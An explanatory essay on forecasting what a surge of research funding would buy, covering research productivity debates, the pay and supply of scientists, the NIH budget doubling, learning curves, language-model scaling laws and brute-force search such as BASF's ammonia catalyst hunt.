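Researchers in one field often benefit from discoveries in another. If an advance in materials science helped chip makers, it raised their output without appearing in their research spending, so their research productivity fell more steeply than measured. Bloom and colleagues therefore do not think such spillovers undermine their conclusion. But if a field has relied on discoveries from other fields, a funding surge for that field alone may achieve less than its past record suggests.

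Overlooking early research would be a more damaging mistake. An analyst who missed half of the chip research from 1971 would double the apparent growth in effort since then. To limit this error, Bloom and colleagues included companies that few people remember, such as Fairchild Camera and Instrument.

The choice of output can also mislead, and Clancy describes two objections to it. The physicist Henry Kressel argues that transistor density is only one aspect of a chip's performance, and that engineers have turned much of their effort to others, such as energy efficiency. Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel argue that most progress comes from new kinds of technology, as when people stopped trying to breed faster horses and built cars. Progress on any one technology could then require more research over time even if progress as a whole did not. Calculations for whole diseases and the whole economy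 partly answer these objections. Doctors have moved from antibiotics to chemotherapy to gene therapy, yet saving a year of life still takes more research than it used to. Total factor productivity is weaker evidence because part of its slowdown since 2000 has little to do with technology. For instance, consumers now spend more on services.

Even where research productivity has clearly fallen, the cause may be something other than ideas getting harder to find. Clancy lists other possible causes, including private companies doing less basic science, an ageing scientific workforce and an academic culture that rewards citations. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, add that Bloom and colleagues can always match the data by choosing a different φ for each field and period, without showing directly that the growing stock of ideas caused the decline.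 They also cite Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that average research productivity falls temporarily while less suitable people are moving into research. A funding surge would draw in such people quickly.

### Are ideas or growth harder to find?

Fort and colleagues dispute the main conclusion itself. They matched American patents to census records on every private nonfarm company with employees from 1977 to 2021. Their data initially seem to support the earlier finding, since research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But they then examined separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth.

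Fort and colleagues found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their starting level. Among publicly listed companies, which many earlier researchers had relied on, the ratio ended below where it began. Fort and colleagues adjust for consumer prices rather than wages, but this can't explain the disagreement, because skilled wages generally rose faster than prices. Adjusting for wages would therefore make the increase larger.

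They also compared each company with itself over time. In the late 1970s, when a company raised its research spending by 10 per cent, it later filed about 2.5 per cent more successful patent applications (an elasticity of 0.26). By 2012 to 2016, the gain was about 4.6 per cent (an elasticity of 0.48).

Patents also remained linked to growth. In the first five years of the data, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at companies whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. In the last five years, the difference was 3.7 points. But the growth common to all patenting companies, whatever their own patents, declined. Fort and colleagues suspect that companies now benefit less from each other's ideas, perhaps because large firms have become better at shutting out rivals. An essay in Asterisk offers a related view, that ideas have become harder to sell.

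These results depend on whether patents measure ideas. Many inventions remain trade secrets, a patent may cover a trivial change, and patent offices change their standards. Fort and colleagues therefore also counted citations from other companies and "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Both rose per research dollar over the whole period, although breakthroughs surged with the personal computer and the internet and then fell back. The steady link between patents and company growth is further evidence that patents did not become worthless. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that the ideas that matter most for growth may be ones nobody patents, and that these may have become harder to find.

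Counting patents also differs from measuring percentage improvements, as Bloom and colleagues do. If a company files ten patents every year, its stock of patents grows by a smaller percentage each year. Fort and colleagues estimate that new patents account for between 1 and 4 percentage points of sales growth among patenting companies in each five-year period, with no upward trend, even though research spending nearly tripled. The growth that patents predict per research dollar therefore fell by more than half. Fort and colleagues offer several explanations, including luck, American companies moving production abroad, and the fact that a company can file more patents a year without its stock growing by a larger percentage. The last explanation returns to DeLong's question about which measure to use, and it probably explains much of the dispute.

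For a funding surge, the elasticities may be the more useful result, because they come from companies that changed their spending. With an elasticity of 0.48, quadrupling a company's research budget would roughly double its patents, and with 0.26 it would raise them by a little over 40 per cent. A company may spend more because it has just seen a promising opening, so the elasticities don't cleanly measure cause and effect. They also don't translate directly into λ for a whole field, where teams may duplicate each other's work or learn from it.

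*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, explains why the dispute matters for AI. If the only problem is that each researcher produces less growth than before, a large number of AI researchers could make up the difference. If the obstacle lies between invention and use, adding researchers, whether human or AI, would help less. A forecaster therefore needs to decide whether to forecast a working technology or its effect on the economy, because a surge could make the technology arrive much sooner but its economic effect only slightly sooner.

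## Working out what a surge of money would buy

When one company raises its research budget, it can hire people from its rivals without changing the going rate of pay. A funding surge reaches every employer in a field at once, and they can't all grow by hiring from each other. The gains that Fort and colleagues measured company by company may therefore overstate what the same percentage rise would do for a whole field. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, starts from the identity that, if scientists are the only input, research spending equals the number of scientists multiplied by their average wage. If the number of scientists can't rise, all the extra money goes into wages.

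To estimate what a funding surge would buy, a forecaster subtracts the share that goes to higher pay, then the share spent on duplicated work, and then allows for delay.

### From the budget to the flow of ideas

The supply elasticity, e, is the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when their pay rises by one per cent. If salaries take the whole budget, the number of researchers grows in proportion to the budget raised to the power e/(1 + e).

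If e is 0.5, that power is 0.5/1.5, or one third. A fourfold budget then multiplies the number of researchers by 4^(1/3) = 1.59 and their pay by 4/1.59 = 2.52. The effect of duplication is captured by λ, the elasticity of new ideas with respect to research effort. If λ is 0.75, the flow of ideas is multiplied by 1.59^0.75 = 1.41. The funder pays four times as much for 1.41 times as many ideas, so each idea costs 2.8 times as much as before.

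If e is 4 instead, the same budget pays for three times as many researchers, who produce 2.3 times as many ideas. The table shows the effect of a fourfold budget, with λ fixed at 0.75 and a goal that was twenty years off before the surge.

| Supply elasticity | Number of researchers | Pay | Flow of ideas | Years to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 4 times | unchanged | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 times | 2.52 times | 1.41 times | 14.1 |
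| 2 | 2.52 times | 1.59 times | 2 times | 10 |
| 4 | 3.03 times | 1.32 times | 2.30 times | 8.7 |
| Unlimited | 4 times | unchanged | 2.83 times | 7.1 |

To estimate how many researchers a field's spending pays for during a surge, a forecaster should divide the spending by the pay of the people the field hires. Bloom and colleagues use the general graduate wage, which hardly changes when one field expands, so dividing by it would count the specialists' pay rises as extra research.

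### How far pay rises

The best-known evidence on pay is *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998), which compares survey data on scientists' wages with changes in government research spending. Federal research spending rose by 11 per cent as a share of GDP between 1980 and 1984, during an American defence build-up. Romer reports Goolsbee's estimates that this raised physicists' wages by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 per cent. According to Postrel's *rerouting the pork barrel*, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise. This makes it less likely that pay was rising for all engineers.

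Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well government research funding works may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. In the formula above, an error of that size corresponds to a supply elasticity of roughly 2 to 3. The physicists' pay rise alone gives a figure nearer 0.7, but this is very rough, because the government was not the only employer of physicists and the build-up may have favoured them. An elasticity of 0.5 is therefore pessimistic for research in general, but reasonable for a field that needs narrow specialists quickly.

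Higher pay also raises costs for other employers of the same workers. If the government bids up the wages of electrical engineers, computer makers with no federal contracts have to pay more too, and some will do less research. If those companies are in the field being forecast, the forecaster has to subtract their lost research from the total.

### Why the supply of scientists responds slowly

Romer attributes the weak response to universities giving students little reason to react to pay. His research assistant asked sixty leading American graduate departments in science and engineering for information, and none supplied the distribution of graduates' salaries, even when he followed up. Seven of ten business schools included salary figures in the application packet. Universities' grading can also discourage students from switching to science. In a sample of 21 selective universities, 54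 per cent of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85 per cent in English.

American universities awarded no more undergraduate engineering degrees in 1995 than in 1981. Doctorates in natural science and engineering rose from about 12,500 a year in 1986 to 19,000 in 1995, but foreign students accounted for most of the increase. They earned 4,500 doctorates in 1986 and 9,000 in 1995, while American citizens went from about 8,000 to about 10,000. These figures are old, but they suggest that the elasticity of a country's supply of scientists and engineers depends heavily on whom it admits.

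Romer argues that governments should spend more on increasing the supply of scientists, since subsidies for hiring them achieve little when there are no more to hire. He proposes grants to universities that train more science undergraduates, exams that measure what those students learn, and new fellowships for graduate study. A forecaster should therefore check whether a surge includes money for training. If it does, the elasticity may be low at first and rise once the new students graduate. Suppose it is 0.5 for eight years and 2 after that. The twenty-year goal then takes 12.3 years, compared with 14.1 if the elasticity stays at 0.5.

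### Moving scientists from other subjects

Hiring from neighbouring fields is faster than training students, but it is expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, offered grants for particular topics. He looked at how close each topic was to the scientists' earlier work and how much money was on offer.

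Similarity to a topic had far more effect than money on whether a scientist applied. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top one per cent for similarity, based on past work, raised the likelihood of applying by roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) includes the abstract of an earlier version of the study. In that version, a funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to get a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small change.

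Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued targeted grants, which may more than make up for the high price. But that price means the supply elasticity depends on what the money is for. A surge that pays for more of the same work can draw on everyone who already does something similar. If the field lacks an idea that might come from a distant subject, the scientists who could bring it will be the most expensive to attract.

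### When most of the money buys equipment

All these results concern research in which salaries are the main cost. Romer accepts that a subsidy can increase real research if it pays for computers or laboratory equipment that manufacturers can readily supply. But he argues that governments that wanted more equipment could get it far more cheaply by subsidising equipment alone, because most research spending goes on salaries. At universities in the 1990s, only 5 to 7 per cent went on equipment. In a field where most of the budget goes on machines, even a general rise in funding can buy much more real research.

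Suppose a field spends half its budget on researchers, whose supply elasticity is 0.5, and half on machines, whose price doesn't rise with demand. If the field keeps this split, quadrupling the budget buys 1.59 times as many researchers and four times as many machines. If extra machines can partly make up for missing people, and the two count equally, research effort rises to the geometric mean, 2.5 times its original level. If machines instead take 80 per cent of the budget, and the mean is weighted by budget share, effort rises to 3.3 times its original level.

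A funding surge buys less if each researcher can use only a fixed amount of equipment. Effort then rises about 1.8 times if half the budget initially goes to machines, and 2.2 times if 80 per cent does. Employers spend much of the money competing for the people who run the machines. Machines can also be scarce, and chips and data centres have long lead times, so a forecaster needs a separate supply elasticity for each major input.

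### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress raised the annual NIH budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion. *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) estimates the real increase at 66 per cent after adjusting for the prices of biomedical research. Adjusting for consumer prices instead gives 76 per cent. Research costs therefore rose only about 6 per cent more than consumer prices, so higher pay and prices evidently absorbed some of the money, but not most of it.

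The number of researchers still grew much more slowly than the budget. While the budget doubled, the number of senior life-science faculty in the United States rose by 13 per cent and the number of postdoctoral researchers in biology by 18 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because they cover whole disciplines, including researchers the NIH didn't fund. The agency's records of new grants show that it increased the size of awards more than their number.

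| New NIH research grants | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number awarded | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 | 3,961 |
| Average value | $217,000 | $345,000 | $360,000 | $383,000 |
| Share of applications that succeeded | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| Applications made per award | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

A bigger grant can pay for better experiments, so this is not in itself a sign of waste. But Freeman and Van Reenen found little clear evidence that the doubling had raised scientific output. The number of biomedical papers American laboratories published each year kept growing at about the same rate as before, and the share of American scientific articles that were in biology and medicine did not rise between 1995 and 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the money, and that a count of papers can miss a rise in quality.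 The count also ends in 2005, before most projects begun in 2003 would have published all their papers.

Another NIH episode allows a more direct comparison. After the 2008 financial crisis, the agency unexpectedly received stimulus money and used it to fund additional research. Clancy's *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D* cites a study by Park, Lee and Kim that compared the resulting publications with those from normally funded work. The additional research did between 7 and 43 per cent worse, depending on the measure. A funder that can tell good proposals from bad ones pays for the best first, so some decline is likely. Even on the measure with the largest decline, the extra money bought more than half as much per dollar as the regular budget did.

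### Why a sudden surge buys less than a gradual rise

Expanding a laboratory disrupts it, because somebody has to hire and train the newcomers and install the equipment. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that the disruption grows faster than the expansion, so that building five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one. Economists often model this disruption as the square of the year's change. Adding 50 laboratories in one year then causes 2,500 units of disruption, while adding ten a year for five years causes 500.

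A fast build-up also leaves a field with too many trainees. A field with 1,000 scientists that loses 5 per cent of them each year needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To double in five years by equal steps, it needs 250 recruits in the first year and 290 in the fifth. In the sixth year, when it only has to replace the people who leave, it needs 100, so openings fall by almost two-thirds even without a budget cut. If the field takes twenty years to double, recruitment peaks at about 150 a year and then falls to 100.

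After 2003, medical researchers had to cope with both that slowdown and a shrinking budget. Congress held the NIH's funding almost flat, and by 2007 it had lost about 11 per cent of its purchasing power. As grants became harder to win, researchers wrote more proposals, which left them less time for research and for reviewing each other's work. About three-quarters of postdoctoral researchers had found academic jobs in the 1970s, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 per cent of the additional postdocs in the 2000s to get a position in academic research.

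A forecast therefore has to account for how long the money will last. If a fourfold budget multiplies the flow of ideas by 1.41 but ends after five years, and the field then returns to its old pace, a goal that was twenty years away arrives only about two years early. A permanent increase would bring it forward by almost six years.

Raising funding slowly also has a drawback, because the new laboratories start work later. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter account of the same research in Issues in Science and Technology, Freeman and Van Reenen accept that a sharp increase is sometimes better. A government facing an epidemic or a war may reasonably pay several times as much to get an answer a year sooner.

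### How long the money takes to work

*Estimating the economic and budgetary effects of research investments* (Gullo, Page and colleagues, 2024) separates the time an agency takes to spend its funding from the time that spending takes to raise productivity, and both delays can be long.

The most thorough evidence on them comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*. They found 257 large changes in research funding in the budgets of five American agencies from 1947 to 2019, counting rises of at least 5 per cent or cuts of at least 2.5 per cent in a year. They read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to learn the reason for each change, and excluded 46 that were responses to recessions, inflation or similar short-term pressures. They then tracked the economy for fifteen years after each of the other 211.

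When Congress approved more money for civilian research, spending barely moved for about eighteen months and peaked after about six years. There were more researchers between roughly three and eight years after the decision, and the number of new science and engineering doctorates rose only after seven or eight. An index of valuable patents rose between years 7 and 13. Productivity across American business increased after 8 to 15 years, by about 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent added to the government's research capital, the accumulated value of its past research after depreciation.

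Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that civilian research earned a return of 140 to 210 per cent. A return of that size follows roughly from their estimate that 1 per cent more government research capital directly raises output by about 0.11 per cent. That capital averaged 6.6 per cent of GDP, so adding 1 per cent to it costs 0.066 per cent of GDP. The yearly gain of 0.11 per cent of GDP is about 167 per cent of that cost. They found no lasting productivity gain from defence research, perhaps because so much of it is secret, but those estimates are very imprecise.

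These returns are per dollar spent, so they already account for any money lost to higher pay and duplicated work. Public research can evidently be a very good investment even when part of the budget goes to raising scientists' wages. Private companies also spent up to 20 cents more on research for each extra federal dollar. This seems to contradict Goolsbee's argument that public money displaces private research, but some of those 20 cents may have gone to the higher wages he describes.

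The results are a weaker guide to the effects of a severalfold surge, because most of the budget changes were much smaller. The big exception is NASA's expansion in the 1960s. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated a similar rise in productivity whether they used only NASA's budget or left it out, though the estimate was less certain without it. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, also worries that politicians may spend more just when a field looks promising. Sputnik, for example, showed Americans both that they were behind and that satellites worked. Fieldhouse and Mertens try to correct for this using the share prices of innovative industries. Clancy favours more public research, but doubts that a tenfold increase would still earn a good return.

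For a single technology, the forecaster can include the delay directly in the calculation. If the flow of ideas stays at its old level for five years, the surge has no visible effect in that time. If the flow then rises to 1.41 times that level, the twenty-year goal takes 15.6 years to reach, compared with 14.1 if the rise is immediate.

### Signs that a field is absorbing the money

Once a surge has begun, a forecaster can replace some of these assumptions with observations.

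- Pay grows faster than headcount. If a field's total pay doubles while its headcount rises by 26 per cent, average pay has gone up by 59 per cent, which implies a supply elasticity of about 0.5. The comparison should use people of similar experience, because average pay also rises when employers hire more senior staff.
- Teams copy each other's projects. Several groups may announce near-identical designs, or apply for grants to do the same experiment. Some repetition is useful as a check on results, but if most new projects resemble old ones, λ is probably low.
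- Researchers wait longer for equipment. Growing queues for machine time, later delivery dates and rising prices for used instruments all suggest that the money has outrun the supply. Budgets that agencies or companies can't spend by the end of the year point the same way.

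## Reading scaling curves and learning curves

A forecaster who knows how many machines or experiments a surge will buy still has to estimate how much they will improve the technology. In some fields, researchers have measured this directly by running the same method with more and more of an input and fitting a curve to its performance. A *scaling law* is a curve that predicts performance from the amount of an input.

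A stable curve is strong evidence that a field is input-limited, because it shows that adding input has repeatedly improved performance. If ten successive increases each brought the expected gain without a change of method, an eleventh probably will too. In an idea-limited field, the curve tends to flatten before it reaches the goal. Forecasters can also use a stable curve to estimate how much input the goal will require.

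### The price of halving an error

Many scaling laws are power laws, in which the error above some floor is proportional to input^(−a). The floor is the error that would remain no matter how much input was added. Halving the error above the floor takes 2^(1/a) times as much input, so the input required rises steeply as a gets smaller.

Suppose a field's best result so far cost $10 million and the price of the input halves every three years. The last two columns show how long a funder would wait before the next halving of the error came within budget.

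| Exponent a | Input needed to halve the error | Cost today | Wait with a $10 million budget | Wait with a $40 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | $40 million | 6 years | none |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times | $10 billion | 30 years | 24 years |
| 0.05 | about 1 million times | $10 trillion | 60 years | 54 years |

Quadrupling the budget saves six years in every row, which is the whole wait when a is 0.5 but only a tenth of the wait when a is 0.05. In the bottom row, the engineers know exactly what to buy, so the field is input-limited in principle. But nobody can afford to buy it, so the field still needs an idea, which might make the input cheaper or, better still, lead to a method with a larger exponent.

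### Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that aircraft became cheaper to build as factories built more of them. Wright's law generalises this to say that unit cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production, the total ever made, doubles. This is also a power law, so the same arithmetic applies. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate exponents that imply cost falls per doubling of 45 per cent for transistors, 23 per cent for solar modules and 5 per cent for wind turbines. At those rates, halving the cost takes about 2.3 times as much cumulative production for transistors, 6 times for solar modules and 17,000 times for wind turbines.

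Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each law to the data up to a given date and compared its forecasts with the later data. Wright's law did best, closely followed by a generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production volume.

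The errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. On a logarithmic scale, the square root of the error rose by about 0.025 for each additional year. Nagy and colleagues also used solar data up to 2009 to forecast the price of electricity from household panels. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

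*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested only the generalised Moore's law, but in more detail. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each from just six years of data. The formula they derived for the errors matched the results well. It implies that, on a logarithmic scale, the error in a forecast 20 years ahead is roughly ten times the error one year ahead. They then used a longer record to forecast the price of solar modules, which was 82 cents per watt in 2013. Their central forecast was that the price would keep falling by about 10 per cent a year, to roughly 15 cents in 2030, with a 5 per cent chance that modules would be no cheaper than in 2013.

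These tests probably make the method look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Most of the data also came from published studies, and analysts may be less likely to publish a curve for a technology that didn't improve. A forecaster can't be sure whether a young technology's cost will fall, as solar power's did, or rise, as nuclear power's did.

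### Separating production from time

The effect of a funding surge depends heavily on whether production or the passage of time brings costs down. Suppose solar modules get 23 per cent cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles every three years. The price then falls by about 8 per cent a year, which fits Moore's law as well as it fits a learning curve. Suppose a subsidy then makes cumulative production double every eighteen months instead. After nine years, modules are 79 per cent cheaper if production drives the fall, but only 54 per cent cheaper if time does, the same as without the subsidy.

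Historical data rarely show whether costs fall because of growing production or simply with time, because production of most technologies has grown at a fairly steady rate. Lafond and colleagues used actual later production figures in their Wright's-law forecasts, which a real forecaster would not have, and the forecasts were still only slightly better than those from Moore's law. Lower prices can also increase production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

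The Second World War, studied in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022), offers a better test, because armies ordered weapons for reasons that had little to do with falling costs. Production also rose and then fell, so it didn't simply track the calendar, according to INET Oxford, the research institute where two of the paper's authors work. The paper found that growing experience and a separate trend over time had contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If the same split held for solar modules, the subsidy in the example would make them about 69 per cent cheaper after nine years, a much smaller reduction than Wright's law alone would predict.

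### The language-model scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

The best-known scaling laws describe language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging in size from 768 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 1.5 billion. They used between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text, where a token is a word or part of a word. They measured each model's *loss*, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the text that comes next.

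Loss fell as a power law, with an exponent of 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model). The trend for compute held over eight orders of magnitude. The model's design mattered much less. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times more compute. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calls this "poor but predictable scaling". He notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. By Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, that lowers the loss by only 19 per cent, yet each model was clearly better than the last. Buying more compute can therefore be worthwhile even when the exponent is small. Ord thinks AI companies did so because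 they could still afford far more compute and the possible benefits were vast, but he doubts that this can go on for long. He told 80,000 Hours that developers had already halved the loss once by increasing compute a millionfold, and that after another such increase it was "probably game over".

Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times bigger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

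Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan and colleagues' earlier result partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers normally lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, so the losses they recorded partway through a run were higher than those a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. This distorted their comparison between using a bigger model and using more data. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend bends slightly as models grow.

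Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60 per cent. The improvement took no extra training compute, so a field on a stable curve can still gain a lot from a better idea.

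### An unknown floor

Kaplan and colleagues knew the loss could never reach zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly, but their equations had no floor. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a floor of 1.69. In their equation, the loss above that floor falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.15, so halving it takes roughly 90 times more compute. The millionfold figure is consistent with this because it refers to halving the whole loss. If the floor is 1.69, a model with a loss of 3 can never halve its whole loss, because 1.5 is below the floor.

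A forecaster can easily get the floor wrong. Suppose a technology's error is now 2.0, and each extra 1 per cent of input has lately cut it by 0.05 per cent. A curve with no floor and an exponent of 0.05 fits these figures, but so does one with a floor of 1.0 and an exponent of 0.1.

| Target error | Extra input if there is no floor | Extra input if the floor is 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 300 times | about 1,000 times |
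| 1.25 | about 12,000 times | about 1 million times |
| 1.0 | about 1 million times | no amount is enough |

If the goal lies below the floor, the field is idea-limited even if its curve has been smooth. A bend in the curve may be an early sign of a floor. Ord takes the bend in Hoffmann and colleagues' results to mean that returns are even worse than a power law, but a power law with a floor would bend in the same way.

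### Extrapolating too far

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how much compute to use when training a model of a given size. For a model with 400 million parameters, well inside the range they had tested, the estimates from the first and third methods differ by about 15 per cent. For one with 10 trillion parameters, over 600 times larger than any they had trained for the analysis, the estimates differ by a factor of more than six. Fusion engineers face a similar risk of error when they use existing machines to predict how well a larger one will hold its heat.

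Theory is little help in deciding how far to trust the curve. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that it is still unclear why language model loss follows a power law.

Kaplan and colleagues recognized that their equations would eventually fail. At about 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten, the loss they predicted from compute fell below the lowest loss their data curve allowed. They suggested that language models might reach their best possible performance around that point, which they considered many orders of magnitude away. Within two years, Gopher's developers had used about two-thirds of that compute to train it. Following Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to use more data removes most of the contradiction, so the apparent limit came largely from a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and data.

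### Measuring the wrong thing

A lower loss is valuable if it makes a model better at useful tasks, which Kaplan and colleagues said researchers still had to check. They also warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in what models can do. Chinchilla mostly did better than Gopher, but it did worse in four of the 57 exam subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics, and it was no less likely to produce toxic text. It scored 14 percentage points higher on questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods, although earlier research had suggested that better prediction of text would not help.

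The quantity a curve measures may not move with the goal. A driving model may get better at predicting traffic without crashing less often, and the price of a television doesn't reflect its picture quality. A forecaster therefore needs evidence that the measured quantity has moved with the goal in the past, and should be less confident where nobody has checked.

### Ideas hidden in a smooth trend

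A steady trend can also hide a series of inventions. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Moore's law as many overlapping S-curves, each for a separate innovation that started slowly, improved quickly and then levelled off. Chip density kept rising because engineers found each new innovation before progress from the earlier ones ran out. Anyone who projects such a trend assumes that new ideas will keep arriving, even if the chart shows only money and transistors.

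Wright's law has the same weakness. Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, but later analysts have applied his law to products whose designs kept changing. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch, uses it to project that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040 if the amount launched keeps growing by 13.3 per cent a year. But the study also finds that around 2010 costs began to fall faster with each doubling, a change that a forecaster who fitted the curve in 2009 would have missed. In the following years SpaceX learned to land and reuse its boosters.

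How to interpret a curve therefore depends on where its points come from. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes using much the same method, so their curve comes close to measuring the effect of the input alone. The points in a cost history come from different years and often from different designs, so they combine the effects of spending and invention. Such a history can predict future costs well if funding continues as before, but it is much weaker evidence that a surge would lower them sooner.

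## Judging whether brute-force search can replace a missing idea

Scaling curves and cost histories help little with a step that nobody knows how to take. But engineers who lack a method can sometimes find one by brute-force search, even when they have little theory for predicting which candidates will work. More money can then make up for the missing idea by paying for more trials.

A search of this kind can succeed if three conditions hold.

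1. The candidates include a solution.
2. Testing a candidate is cheap, and the results are trustworthy.
3. Many trials can run at the same time.

BASF, a German chemical company, met all three when it looked for a catalyst to make ammonia, the raw material of nitrogen fertiliser. By 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber had shown that nitrogen and hydrogen would combine under high pressure, but his best catalysts were uranium and osmium, and osmium is extremely rare. Alwin Mittasch's team at BASF built small reactors that could test a few grams of material at a time, and ran many side by side. By 1912 the team had run about 6,500 tests on some 2,500 substances. The best was iron with small amounts of other oxides, and BASF opened an ammonia factory the next year. Chemists took decades more to work out how the catalyst works.

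The search still depended on Haber's idea of using high pressure. Hardly any ammonia forms at ordinary pressure and the temperatures these catalysts need, however good the catalyst is. A team that tested every known substance without raising the pressure would have found nothing useful. Mittasch was looking for a catalyst for a known process, and he knew from Haber's work where to look.

### How many trials a search needs

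If each trial independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Number of trials | Chance of success if p is one in a million | Chance of success if p is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 22% | 0.025% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 95% | 0.3% |

Paying for a million trials instead of 250,000 nearly triples the chance of at least one success if each trial has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. If each trial's chance is one in a billion, the extra trials quadruple the overall chance, but failure remains almost certain.

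Forecasters rarely know in advance the probability p that a single trial will succeed, and failed trials only put an upper limit on it. After a million failures, a forecaster can be 95 per cent confident that p is below about three in a million. It might be one in a billion, or zero if the candidates don't include a solution.

The number of candidates also grows very quickly as a design gets more complicated. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*, the DeepMind researcher Alhussein Fawzi points out that there are more possible algorithms for multiplying two 3-by-3 grids of numbers than atoms in the universe. Even a design with 20 independent choices and ten options for each has 10^20 candidates. A computer that tested a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to test them all, and four such computers would need about 800. If somebody discovered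 a rule that settled three of the choices, one computer could finish in about three years.

### Why the best result improves slowly

Researchers often already have something that works and are searching for something better. Suppose candidate quality follows a bell curve. The best of 100 candidates will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. Expanding the search from one million candidates to four million adds less than 0.3. An idea that improved the average candidate by one standard deviation would help a search of a million candidates as much as testing about 250 times as many.

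Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, built a theory of technological progress on this kind of search. In his model, researchers draw new techniques at random from fixed distributions, and a draw is an improvement only if it beats every earlier one. After n draws from one distribution, the chance that the next is the best yet is 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution's shape. Each doubling of the total number of draws therefore brings about 0.7 improvements on average, so researchers must keep doubling their cumulative effort to improve at a steady rate. Kortum used the model to explain why American research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant.

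The size of each improvement does depend on the distribution of candidates. In an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), Kortum shows that steady percentage growth requires a Pareto distribution, in which outstanding candidates are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

In this model, a funding surge has its largest effect at the start. A field that has searched at a steady rate for twenty years can expect 0.4 improvements over the next ten years if it continues at that rate, and 1.1 if it searches four times as fast. That is 2.7 times as many improvements rather than four times, because a faster search also raises the standard that later candidates have to beat.

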